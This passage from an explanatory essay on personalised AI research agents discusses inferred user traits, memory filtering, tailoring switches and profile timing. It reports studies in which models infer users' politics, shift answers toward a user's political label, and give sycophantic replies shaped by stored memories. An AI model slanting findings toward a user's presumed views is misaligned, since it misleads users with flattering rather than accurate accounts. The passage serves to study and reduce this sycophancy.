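Tailoring a report to inferred traits is harder to defend. MyScholarQA inferred that a researcher might not be a native English speaker. That inference was of no use in writing the report, because language background has no bearing on what the literature shows. If the agent left out technical disputes because of such an inference, the researcher would get a weaker account of the research than a colleague who asked the same question.

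A model may infer a user's politics even when the profile leaves them out. In the study by Jain and colleagues, the models were given only students' ordinary chats. GPT-4.1 Mini's description of the student's political views was at least somewhat accurate for 71% of participants, and Claude's for 45%. When a model guesses wrong, the user may get a report slanted towards views they don't hold.

A user's political label can even outweigh the opinion the user expresses. When a user described as a committed conservative expressed a left-leaning opinion, two of the models Fu and colleagues tested, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, moved almost seven points to the right on a scale from −10 to 10. A conservative who favours a bottled water ban might therefore get a report against it. An agent would do better to use a sensitive trait only when the user has supplied it for that task and it is relevant to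 the advice.

### Broader answers, filters and switches

Users seem not to mind getting a broader answer than they asked for. Leung and Urminsky had 793 people ask a chatbot how age affects mental abilities. Half got an answer that kept closely to their question, and half got a balanced one of about the same length. The balanced answers changed people's beliefs more, and users found them just as useful and relevant. This weakens the excuse that users will dislike a report with evidence they didn't request, though it doesn't prove that people's new beliefs were more accurate.

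A research agent could search once in the user's terms and once in neutral terms, then draw on both. But it shouldn't automatically give opposing evidence equal space. If nine good studies agree and one poor study doesn't, a report that treats the two sides as equal is also biased.

Relying on users to correct themselves works less well. Before some people searched, Leung and Urminsky asked them how their beliefs might differ if they used the opposite search term. This roughly halved the gap between those who searched for caffeine's benefits and those who searched for its risks, from 1.67 to 0.87 points on a seven-point scale. Prompting people to do a second search didn't reduce the influence of their earlier beliefs.

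Filtering memories before the model sees them can reduce sycophancy, but it also makes models less able to use helpful memories. When Pulipaka and colleagues let through only memories that closely matched the question, the strictest setting cut the average rate of sycophantic failures from 88% to 14% but raised the share of cases where models failed to make full use of a helpful memory from 20% to 97%. Having another language model choose the memories barely affected sycophancy. An automatically optimised prompt was a better compromise. It told models to judge whether each memory was relevant and never to treat the user's opinions as fact. Giving the model a political persona of its own is not a solution, since Fu and colleagues found that this changed the model's starting position but hardly changed how far a user could move it.

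Users should also be able to switch tailoring off, as several products already allow for chat memory. But a switch helps only people who suspect a problem, and a report written without a profile can still adopt the slant of a leading question. A more useful control would show the tailored and untailored findings side by side. That would double the cost of the research, which seems acceptable for a decision that affects a whole campus.

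Changing when the agent sees the profile might avoid most of the problem. In chat experiments, models made fewer factual errors and omissions when they settled the content of an answer before seeing the user's preferences. The same order might protect neutrality, though nobody seems to have tested this with research reports. The agent would still need the user's circumstances during the search, or it would miss evidence about campus shops, but it doesn't need their opinions until it has written the findings. It could know from the start that the manager runs the shops, and learn that he opposes the ban only when it writes the advice.
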